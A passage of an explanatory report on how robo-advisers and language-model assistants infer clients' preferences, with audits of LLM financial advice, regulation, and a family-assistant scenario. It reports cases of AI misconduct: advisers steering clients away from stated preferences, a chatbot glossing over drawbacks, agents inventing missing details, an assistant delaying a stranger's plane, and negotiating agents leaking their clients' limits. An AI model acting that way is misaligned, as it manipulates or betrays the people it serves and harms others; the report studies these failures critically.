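Despite this result, an observer can still learn preferences from behaviour, but only with some assumptions about people that behaviour alone can't supply. Finance theory provides a few, such as that investors like high returns and dislike variance. These assumptions rule out a client who does the opposite of what they want, but don't reveal whether a client expects a return of 5% or 2%. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a mistaken forecast belongs to the planner, so an adviser still has to make an assumption about it.

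Later research examined how much harm a slightly wrong behavioural model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the assumption that people choose perfectly is not robust to any misspecification, whereas Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds. That is a reason to prefer methods that allow for mistakes. But Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

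These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Errors in the two-asset portfolio formula are milder than in the worst cases, because an adviser that underestimates the client's forecast by 10% also underestimates γ by 10%. But forecasts of 2% and 5% differ by a much larger proportion, and a sensible investor might hold either one.

### Machines that stay uncertain

An adviser that can't tell which of two explanations is right can keep considering both. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine assigns probabilities to a range of possible reward functions and updates them as it learns more. It can ask a question when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble of asking.

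Suppose an adviser is confident in its own 5% forecast but thinks the client with 40% in stocks is equally likely to have a γ of 3.9 or 1.5. If it has to act immediately, the best compromise is 57% in stocks. This costs an average of 0.32 percentage points of return a year compared with knowing the client's γ, or about $120 on a $37,500 account. A question that revealed γ would be worth asking even if it took an hour of the client's time, which Alsabah and colleagues value at about $30. On a $5,000 account, the improved return would take about two years to cover that $30.

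Asking the client what return they expect from stocks would separate the two explanations, but another general question about willingness to take risks might not.

The "ask" option in Alsabah and colleagues' model is similar, but their adviser asks a fixed number of times, however consistent the client's choices are, and then stops for good. An adviser in an assistance game could stop early with a consistent client and ask again if something unexpected happened.

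Even a machine that stays uncertain needs a behavioural model to interpret what the person says and does, and it can't learn that something is true if it assigned that possibility zero probability. If a robo-adviser ruled out from the start that a client might expect only 2%, it would become more and more confident in the wrong γ. The theory also assumes that the machine has no other goal, which was not true of Schwab's robo-adviser when the firm profited from its clients' cash.

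### When the advice changes the preference

An adviser can influence the preference it is trying to measure, but these methods mostly treat that preference as independent of the advice. Suppose a client with a γ of 3.9 would choose 40% in stocks, but the service starts the account at 60% and the client never changes it. Inverse optimisation would then give a γ of 2.6, because the software would be treating its own recommendation as evidence of what the client wants. To avoid this, a firm would have to record which holdings the client chose and which the client left unchanged.

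Some advisers might influence clients on purpose. Capponi and colleagues consider a client who wants fewer stocks in recessions, even though their model assumes that stocks offer better returns for their risk then. They simulated ten years for a client who normally holds 60% in stocks. Cutting this to 42% in recessions gave an average return of 5.3% a year, keeping it at 60% gave 6.1%, and raising it to 78% gave 6.8%. They recommend encouraging the client to stay at 60%, and acknowledge that this amounts to "changing" the client's risk aversion.

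The higher returns don't show that the client is better off. In this model, the client's extra caution in a recession is a real preference, not a temporary reaction to bad returns, so the adviser would override what the client wants. The adviser in the simulation also knows immediately when a recession starts, which is unrealistic, although a fixed 60% doesn't depend on that.

In their slides, Capponi and colleagues suggest other ways to keep clients invested, such as emphasising projected long-term wealth and restricting consultations when the economy is bad. Showing long-term results could help clients understand their choices, as simulated returns seemed to do in Bradbury and colleagues' experiments. Restricting consultations is harder to justify, because it would also stop the adviser from learning that a client has lost their job, which is more likely in a recession and reduces the client's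 risk capacity.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine is manipulating someone or overriding their preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. A firm that got nervous clients to accept portfolios they would later regret would meet this definition. But applying it requires knowing the clients' real preferences, which their behaviour alone can't reveal.

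## Chatbots and AI agents that advise on money

An adviser can learn things from a conversation that neither a fixed questionnaire nor an account record shows. A client can explain in their own words why they hold 40% in stocks, and the adviser can ask about anything unclear. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made such conversations cheap.

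### Finding out what a client wants by talking

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people recruited at a university. The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024. Each participant played an invented investor described in a short story. The story implied three preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends, but did not list them. The model asked questions until it judged that it had covered everything, typically after about five minutes, and software then summarised the answers as a profile. A human financial expert did the same task with other participants.

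The table shows the share of preferences that each adviser got right. Guessing would score 50%.

| Invented investor | Human expert | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, wants steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

The expert talked to only three participants per investor, so one more mistake would have lowered any of the expert's first three scores by 11 points. The gap for the risk-taking investor is harder to dismiss because it is much larger and the model had 40 conversations about that investor.

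Participants caused some of the errors, for example by confusing growth stocks with value stocks. Others came from the model, which sometimes recorded a preference that contradicted what the participant had said. This was more likely when the participant was unsure or wanted incompatible things. One kind of investor asked for stocks that recessions don't affect, but also for companies that sell non-essential goods, whose sales fall in recessions. FINRA advises pointing out the conflict to such a client and asking again. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest adding a step that detects contradictions, but they did not test one.

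The experiment was also easier than real advice in one respect. Every invented investor had definite preferences for the model to recover, but a real client may not have made up their mind.

### Whether users can tell good advice from bad

The participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Takayanagi and colleagues compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.11 when the model had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it had the profile from the first conversation.

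The quality of the profile seemed to matter a great deal. The correlation was 0.48 when the profile had captured more than half of the preferences, and −0.23 when it had not. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a model with a wrong profile steers people towards the wrong stocks. That may be right, but misreading the story could also have led a participant both to misinform the model and to rank the stocks badly.

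Participants hardly noticed whether the advice was personalised. On a seven-point scale, they rated the personalised adviser 5.7 for understanding their needs and the adviser without a profile 5.8. The personalised adviser scored clearly higher only for providing the financial knowledge they needed. With 29 people in this comparison, the study could have missed small differences, but it gives little reason to expect that users will spot bad advice by themselves.

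The adviser's manner affected trust more than the quality of its advice did. In a second comparison, the model played either an extroverted adviser or a conscientious one. People's rankings were somewhat closer to the expert's after they talked to the conscientious adviser (0.26 against 0.12), though this gap may be due to chance. But they were more willing to reuse the extroverted adviser, which used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The experiment varied the adviser's tone, not how readily it agreed with the client, so this is not quite flattery. Still, a company choosing between the two by user ratings would probably pick the extroverted one.

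Current chatbots are far more capable than Llama-3.1 8B and probably invent fewer preferences. The result about users is likely to hold for longer, because someone who can't judge a stock will find it hard to judge advice about one, whichever model gives it.

### The same client on two different days

*Same Person, Different Advice* (October 2026) tested seven recent models using a US government survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They chose one of four statements each time, and about 41% chose a different statement in 2009. For 800 of the surveyed households, *Same Person, Different Advice* asked each model twice what share of the household's financial assets should be in stocks. Both requests gave the same age, education, income and wealth, and only the answer about risk could differ.

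The table shows how many percentage points the recommended share in stocks moved. The last column shows how far it moved when the researchers sent an identical request twice, as a check on randomness.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
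| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models are therefore fairly consistent when the input is the same. The instability comes from the client's answer, and almost all of it carries through to the advice. Rewording the request changed the size of these movements by at most 2.5 points. One rewording told the model that it must act in the client's best interest, so this fiduciary instruction did not make the model more careful with an unstable answer.

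This one answer also outweighed almost everything else in the models' advice. When 100 households gave every answer from 0 to 10, the recommended share in stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth. Several German robo-advisers similarly based the portfolio on risk aversion alone. Human advisers seem to react less. *Same Person, Different Advice* cites research by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as that of human advisers.

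How much should the advice move? Classical test theory suggests an answer. If the client's other circumstances partly predict their attitude to risk, the adviser should start from that prediction and move only part of the way towards what the client said:

weight on the answer = (reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. In the survey, reliability was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so the weight on the client's answer is 0.33. If a client's age and finances point to level 2 on the four-level scale and the client picks level 3, the best estimate is 2.33.

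The models were far from this benchmark. Five reacted to the answer almost as strongly as when the researchers told them it was very reliable, and the two Claude models reacted somewhat less strongly. By this benchmark, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. That estimate assumes that every changed answer was an error, but the 2008 crisis came between the two surveys and some people had presumably changed their minds. If reliability is set at a generous 0.8, six models' advice still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should have, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was close to the benchmark.

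The advice was least stable for younger clients, changing by an average of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also gave their answers more weight. Wealth made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for age, income and education. The profiles did not mention gender or ethnicity, so the audit can't show whether the models advise those groups differently.

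### Warning the model or asking the client

The researchers first told the models that answers to this question are unreliable. Most models then reacted less to those answers, but they also moved all clients towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had refused to take any financial risk got an average of 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

Under the mean-variance assumptions used earlier, moving all these clients to 22% is a poor bet. A client who really wants 4% loses about 2 percentage points of return a year by holding 22%, while a client who would be happiest with 22% loses only about 0.4 points by holding 4%. The move makes sense only if fewer than about 15% of the clients meant what they said.

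A follow-up question worked much better than the warning. 200 households gave an answer one level away from their previous one. If the model advised immediately, the recommended share in stocks moved by an average of 33.5 points. If it first asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice reflected it in full. The warning could not distinguish mistakes from deliberate changes, and it roughly halved the response to both.

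This supports FINRA's preference for resolving contradictions over averaging them. But it is a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and wrote consistently clear replies for the client. The participants who confused growth and value stocks might have confirmed the wrong answer. The model also had the client's earlier answer to compare with, which a chatbot usually lacks when a stranger asks it about money.

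When a client says little, the model has to fill the gaps. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave a standard risk questionnaire to GPT, Gemini and Llama models as if they were the investors. Gemini's answers were moderate and highly consistent, Llama's were more conservative, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. Assigning a model an age, wealth or investment experience changed its answers, by different amounts for each model. These default risk profiles could influence the advice given to a client who provides few details, though the experiment measured the models' own answers and not their advice.

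### How a conversation differs from a questionnaire

Clients filling in a questionnaire all get the same questions and can choose only from the listed answers. In a conversation, a client who may need half the money early can say so, and the adviser can ask how likely that is and how soon it might happen. The adviser can also ask why a client is nervous, to separate risk tolerance from expectations about the market, which most questionnaires confuse.

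The drawback is that two clients never have quite the same conversation. Yan and colleagues could measure the effect of reversing a list of options because every client saw one of two fixed lists. A chatbot writes each question during the conversation, so the wording and order may push one client towards caution and the next towards risk, and the firm would not know which way each client had been pushed.

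Using a language model also makes it harder to reconstruct why a client got a certain portfolio. A robo-adviser that scores a questionnaire can show examiners the formula it used. A firm that lets a language model choose the portfolio can hand over the transcript, but that doesn't show how the model got from the client's words to 60% in stocks. The model's own explanation of its choice may also be inaccurate.

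Regulators can still test such an adviser from the outside. The audit of seven models took about 77,000 requests and cost roughly $160, a trivial sum for a regulator or a firm. Such an audit can show how much advice changes when one fact changes, which is more than a reader could learn from transcripts. But the audit used short, standard requests, and a long conversation can take far too many paths to test them all. The firm would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

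A sensible compromise is to let the language model hold the conversation and a fixed formula choose the portfolio. The model would turn the client's words into a few recorded facts and ratings, which the client would confirm before the formula used them. *Same Person, Different Advice* similarly recommends that firms discount unreliable answers in ordinary code, where someone can check the calculation, rather than in instructions to the model. The formula makes the choice of portfolio reproducible, but an error in the conversation would still affect the result.

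### What people use in late 2026

Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots about money. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The sample leaves out people over 40 and those with no interest in investing, so the figures don't describe the whole population.

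The broadest official account is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance that the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. About 26% of UK consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional advice. These figures compare trust with use, but they suggest that chatbots could soon reach more people than advisers do.

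Some software also acts on its advice. Mills describes a spectrum of autonomy that starts with a person using AI as a tool. Further along, AI recommends and the person decides, or AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the far end, AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors the results. Robo-advisers have in one sense been at the far end for years, because they rebalance accounts without asking the client, but they follow a fixed rule. A brokerage agent built on a language model can decide what to buy and when, within limits such as a maximum amount per trade.

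Those limits protect the client from the worst outcomes, but they are weak evidence of what the client wants. They show only which portfolios the client has ruled out, whereas a suitability assessment is meant to find one that fits. If a client tells an agent to keep stocks below 80% of the account, the agent can hold 79% and still comply. But if the client would be happiest with 50%, holding 79% costs them about 0.4 percentage points of return a year.

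According to Mills, about one in five UK adults are open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, especially on debt, pensions and investments. These decisions are complex and high-stakes, and people often have little experience of them, so mistakes in them are the hardest to notice.

### Who has a duty to the client

EconoTimes reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Whether a suitability duty applies could therefore depend on which app a person uses, even if the model and its recommendation are the same.

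Mills warned in July 2026 that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions "without clear oversight", and recommended that the FCA "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter" (the boundary of what it regulates). Stanciuc reported that Mills wanted the UK to review whether the models themselves need regulating (*A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, 2026). The law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the boundary within three to six months (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

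The FCA's response has been more cautious. On 19 October Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred. The FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Rusu asked chatbot providers for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. The FCA is including six of the review's seven recommendations in its current work. On 22 October Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not push for legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

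This is consistent with the FCA's general policy of relying on existing regulations for AI rather than adding new ones. The FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech from June 2026, gives one reason: technology moves so fast that "legislation will never keep up". That is a good argument against detailed rules about particular technologies, but a weaker one against extending a general duty, since the duty to give suitable advice has already survived the move from human advisers to questionnaires.

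In November 2026 the FCA reminded regulated firms that using AI agents does not relieve the business or its senior managers of their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, which the regulator does not usually supervise.

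In the United States, a registered adviser owes the same fiduciary duty whether it uses a language model or a questionnaire. The legal position of a general chatbot's maker is less clear. The Advisers Act covers those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but it excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court relied on the fact that such publications give impersonal advice. A chatbot that suggests a portfolio after a user describes their debts and children is not much like a newsletter in this respect. Its maker could still argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of giving investment advice.

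In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for predictive data analytics and similar technology that influences investors. Brokers and advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. A firm that tested different orders of answer options and kept the most profitable one could well have broken the rule. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so it must rely on general duties, as it did against Schwab. The rule would not have covered general chatbots, because it would have applied only to brokers and advisers.

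ESMA's position on firms that use AI is similar to the FCA's. In May 2024 it said that EU investment firms using AI must meet their usual obligations under MiFID II, including suitability, and that management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It has relied on warnings for general-purpose chatbots, and in 2025 it cautioned retail investors against depending on public AI tools for investment decisions. MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client. As in Britain and America, this raises the question of whether a chatbot is giving advice when it answers someone who has described their finances.

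### Whether to extend the duty

The main argument for extending suitability duties is that they should apply to whoever shapes the decision. Mills points out that the owner of the AI a consumer relies on may influence which products the consumer sees and how they are ranked. Schwab's clients lost money because the firm behind the software profited from their cash, and a chatbot company that took payment for promoting a fund would have a similar incentive. Takayanagi and colleagues' results suggest that users would not notice if the company acted on it.

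Many consumers also don't realise that they would have no formal route to recourse after taking investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, only 40% knew this. Disclaimers could inform the others, but would not help anyone judge the advice.

Some lawyers doubt that an extension would need new law. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's view of general-purpose AI deserves serious scrutiny, while accepting that there are real legal complications. Firms that already bear the duty have a commercial reason to want it extended. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, the trade body PIMFA called for a level playing field for regulated firms. Its argument may still be right, but applying the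 same rules to all firms benefits customers only if those rules protect them.

The case for leaving the boundary where it is starts with the people who get no advice. According to Mills, UK savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reported that financial firms welcomed the review's suggestions for using AI to cut the cost of advice. If a chatbot provider had to assess each user's finances and take responsibility for the result, it might refuse to discuss investments. With targeted support, the UK has already accepted a lighter assessment so that more people get some help.

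Even unreliable advice can help someone who would otherwise hold only cash. Under the usual assumptions, a person who would be happiest with 50% in stocks loses 1.25 percentage points of return a year by holding none. If a chatbot suggests 80% and the person follows the advice, the loss is about 0.45 points. But very cautious people can easily end up worse off. Someone whose ideal is 4% loses 0.1 points a year by staying in cash, and would be worse off with more than 8% in stocks than with none. Cheap guidance therefore does the most good for people who are willing to take risk but have never invested.

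Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells risk-profiling software, told International Adviser that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap, and that firms would need "auditable suitability logic". Davies has a commercial interest in this view, but the audit of seven models supports it. A model that changes a client's stock allocation by 30 percentage points because of one changed answer needs some check on its recommendations before they reach the portfolio.

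The two sides disagree less than they seem to if the duty depends on what the software does. Explaining what an index fund is, or why credit card debt should be paid off first, carries little risk and helps many people, so a full suitability assessment would be excessive. Robo-advisers choose and trade portfolios under a fiduciary duty, and software that does the same should not be held to a lower standard because it uses a language model.

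The hardest case is when someone connects a general-purpose agent to an ordinary brokerage account. The agent's maker can say it supplied a general tool, and the broker can say it only carried out the customer's orders. Both may be right under current rules, in which case nobody has checked whether the trades suit the customer. Rusu said in October that the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The framework could cover this case, but the FCA has not said when it will be ready.

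## What carries over to AI that infers its users' goals

Preference-inferring AI uses a person's answers, conversation or behaviour to estimate what they want, then acts on the estimate. Robo-advisers are a narrow example. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are becoming preference-inferring AI too as they start to book, buy and write on people's behalf. The argument for applying lessons from robo-advice to these assistants is by analogy. Both kinds of software act on preferences estimated from limited evidence, and both may serve the interests of the company that runs them, so practices that help in one should help in the other.

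Some researchers have drawn parts of this connection. Alsabah and colleagues write that a robo-adviser is useful only if its valuation of risks and benefits is aligned with the investor's preferences, and Wang and Wong describe their learning problem as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Writers who want AI assistants to owe users a fiduciary duty compare the assistants with financial advisers, mostly when discussing conflicts of interest. But nobody seems to have directly tested whether a particular suitability practice, such as resolving contradictory answers, carries over to general assistants, so any rule based on one is inferred from separate bodies of evidence.

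### Testing the premises

Robo-advisers and general AI assistants both have thin evidence of what their users want, though for different reasons. A robo-adviser has a handful of answers from the client. A general assistant gets much of its manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards responses with high predicted ratings. The raters are strangers to the user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that they usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than saying what they would want for themselves. The assistant may also have months of conversation with the user, which is far more material than a questionnaire provides, but having more behaviour to explain doesn't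 remove the identification problem.

Robo-advisers and AI assistants both take actions, but an assistant's actions are more varied and often harder to undo. A robo-adviser can sell a fund it shouldn't have bought, though the client may have lost money in the meantime. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

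The premise about the provider's interest also holds. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbots that carry advertising, notes that a sponsored product comparison may favour a product that fits the user less well. The paper adds that a more capable model can make advertising more valuable because it interprets the user's requirements better. Skill at inferring preferences is therefore valuable to advertisers as well as users.

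Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because a practice that works in finance may depend on something general assistants lack.

| | Robo-advice | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the software has to infer | Mainly how much risk the client wants and can bear | Open-ended goals, which may conflict |
| Outcomes | Returns, losses and fees | Often nothing that anyone measures |
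| Who answers for the result | A licensed firm with a legal duty to the client | A company whose duties are mostly unsettled |
| What counts as good advice | An established theory of portfolios | No agreed theory |

The last difference is probably the most important. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses the prudent investor rule, which many US states have adopted for trustees. The rule ties a trustee's duty of care to modern portfolio theory, so the law settles much of what "best interest" means. No such rule can define a good holiday or determine how an assistant should weigh a school play against a work trip.

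A client's returns don't show whether the level of risk was right, so measurable outcomes are less of an advantage than they seem. Having a licensed firm helps more with enforcement than with finding out what someone wants. The practices most likely to carry over are those that don't need an agreed theory or a single scale.

### A family's assistant

Suppose an AI assistant books travel, buys groceries and keeps the calendar for two parents and two children. In March one parent tells it to book a week by the sea in August. The family has always chosen good hotels, and the assistant finds one that costs $3,000 without refunds or $3,400 with free cancellation.

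On average, the first rate is cheaper unless the chance of cancelling is above about 12%. But suppose the parent's employment contract ends in June and the family has $4,000 in savings. Losing $3,000 could then leave the family unable to pay the rent, which the comparison of average costs ignores. The family's past bookings are evidence of what it wants, while the contract and the savings are evidence of what it can afford to lose. An assistant that combined all this evidence into a general liking for expensive travel would let the bookings offset the contract and the savings, just as some scored questionnaires let a client's willingness to take risks offset a limited capacity to bear losses.

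Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and tells the models to consider the user's long-term wellbeing too. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends separating the outcomes people want from the methods they are using to reach them. The suitability rules add a more specific check on whether the person could bear the loss if the plan went wrong.

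Capacity for loss is hard to assess in ordinary life because it covers money, time, health and friendships, and no short form collects all of that. An assistant could read a family's bank statements and employment contracts, but that would be intrusive. Benthall and Shekman list data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping data only when a legitimate purpose requires it, among the possible duties of loyalty. Asking for information in proportion to the possible loss seems workable. The assistant needs no financial information to buy toothpaste, and before an expensive non-refundable booking it can ask whether losing the money would cause a problem.

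### When to ask and when to act

Now suppose one parent has asked for somewhere quiet and the other for plenty to do. FINRA prefers resolving such contradictions to averaging them. The argument for this is stronger here than in finance, because a hotel halfway between a remote island and a resort town may suit nobody, while a portfolio halfway between two others at least exists and has predictable properties.

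*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for such cases. If one action is acceptable under every plausible reading of the request, the assistant should take it. If each reading is feasible but no action suits them all, it should ask. If nothing satisfies the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. In the family's case, a quiet hotel with a good children's club would satisfy both parents, so the assistant could book it without asking. If every hotel was over budget in August, it could suggest the last week of July. In the paper's tests, which included scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, even language models that correctly decided to ask did not always produce a usable question.

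The main practical objection to "just ask" is that current models are often bad at asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, especially in long conversations, and in which agents invented missing details. Telling models to ask more doesn't necessarily help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. RLHF may be part of the cause. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), it discourages questions because it rewards single responses that people rate highly.

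Some of this looks fixable. Li, Wu and Meng train models with a reward based on how much the user's reply improves the chance of a correct answer. The software around the model matters too. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that the same model asked the user questions three times as often in one coding program as in another, possibly because the first gave it an explicit tool for doing so.

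An assistant also needs to know which questions are worth the interruption. Suppose the wrong hotel would leave the family $300 worse off and the assistant has a 50% chance of guessing wrong. A question that settles the matter is worth $150. If the wrong toothpaste would annoy them as much as losing $1, and the assistant has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, the question is worth 20 cents and the assistant should buy some without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this kind of calculation into an assistance game. The result depends on having a realistic model of the user, so the researchers gave their assistant a different model from the one that generated the simulated users' replies. This makes the test tougher than most of the robo-adviser simulations.

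Being cautious when unsure carries over less well. In a portfolio, caution clearly means holding fewer stocks. Holiday choices have no similar scale from risky to safe, and doing nothing can be the riskier choice if the hotel is about to fill up. Anthropic says more generally that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". A better equivalent is to prefer actions that the user can reverse. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with steps that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the family's case, the assistant could spend the extra $400 on a room with free cancellation and then ask its question, which would leave time to find out about the job.

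If the parent insists on the non-refundable rate, the SEC staff's approach to overrides suggests that the assistant should explain its concern and then book that rate. Anthropic gives Claude almost the same instruction for software. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes.

This is harder in a household partly because frequent warnings lose their effect. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) argues this about disclosures of conflicts of interest, which people dismiss when they appear everywhere, and it probably applies to other warnings too. If an assistant objects to every purchase, its user is likely to ignore the objection to the $3,000 one.

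An override may also affect someone else. The parent who insists on the cheaper rate is also risking the other parent's savings. Benthall and Shekman tell designers to identify all of a system's principals, meaning the people it acts for, before assessing their interests. They borrow the duty of impartiality from trust law, which lets a trustee treat beneficiaries differently but not out of favouritism or self-interest. An assistant that obeyed whichever parent typed last would in effect favour the one who used it more. Requiring both parents' approval for large joint purchases would be fairer.

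An assistant's actions can also affect people outside the family. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a user has scheduled an anniversary dinner and a dinner with the secretary-general for the same time, and the assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own regard for other people, with some hard limits for users who have none. The suitability rules offer little guidance on harm to others, because a client's choice of portfolio rarely harms a stranger.

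### Asking again as life changes

The duty to keep a client's information current has a clear counterpart for an assistant that remembers its users, because a preference that was accurate when it was stored in March may be wrong by August.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how often this happens. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described experiences they had planned. For each experience, they rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may come from the same inconsistency in people's answers that affects risk questionnaires, so the true rate of change could be lower.

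They then tested 25 language models on simulated users with six months of conversation. In one case, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion became a chief executive and now preferred direct answers, but never said so. All 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer the newest Claude model, scored highest at 52.8%. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models tested rose by 11 to 22 points. A well-timed question could get that sentence from a real user, but this is an inference, because the test supplied the sentence instead of having the models ask for it.

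Most preferences probably don't need frequent checking. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that, across 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, users kept returning to the same category in 77% and lost interest in 13%. It makes sense to check again when someone starts a new job, has a child or moves, and otherwise to leave them alone. A model of robo-advice, *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (2021), could complement this approach. Since clients won't spend much time talking to an adviser, it calculates how long the adviser can go without contact before its strategy drifts too far from the ideal one.

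*STALE* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, warns that an incorrect update can overrule a preference the user still holds. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), systems that searched past conversations rarely produced the relevant preference when the assistant needed it. A system that kept notes in files did better but applied preferences too broadly. For example, the family's assistant might remember that a parent likes early flights for work and book a 6 a.m. departure for a trip with two children. Recording the context along with the preference would help, and so would letting the family read and correct the notes.

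### Testing with invented users

Audits carry over well because testers can easily invent users and don't need a theory of what is best. A tester could create two families that differ only in income, or send the same request from each parent's account, and check whether the bookings differ for a good reason.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) audited agents that negotiate for people over things like refunds and deposits. It used fixed rules to check the negotiation logs for breaches of five duties from agency law, which governs people who act for others. Across 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations that succeeded without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality ranged from 6% to 75%. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty. Some models revealed the most their client would pay, or the least they would accept, in up to 80% of negotiations, and one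 such disclosure wiped out everything the client stood to gain. If the family's assistant told a cottage owner that the family could pay $3,400, they would end up paying that much.

Users would struggle to notice this, because they would see only that the assistant had got them a deal. Training can reduce the problem. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to cut the per-response rate at which small models leaked exploitable information by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges.

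As with robo-advisers, this kind of audit can't show whether the software would misunderstand a real person. Scripts also cover only the situations their writers thought of, and far more situations can arise with a general assistant than with a portfolio questionnaire.

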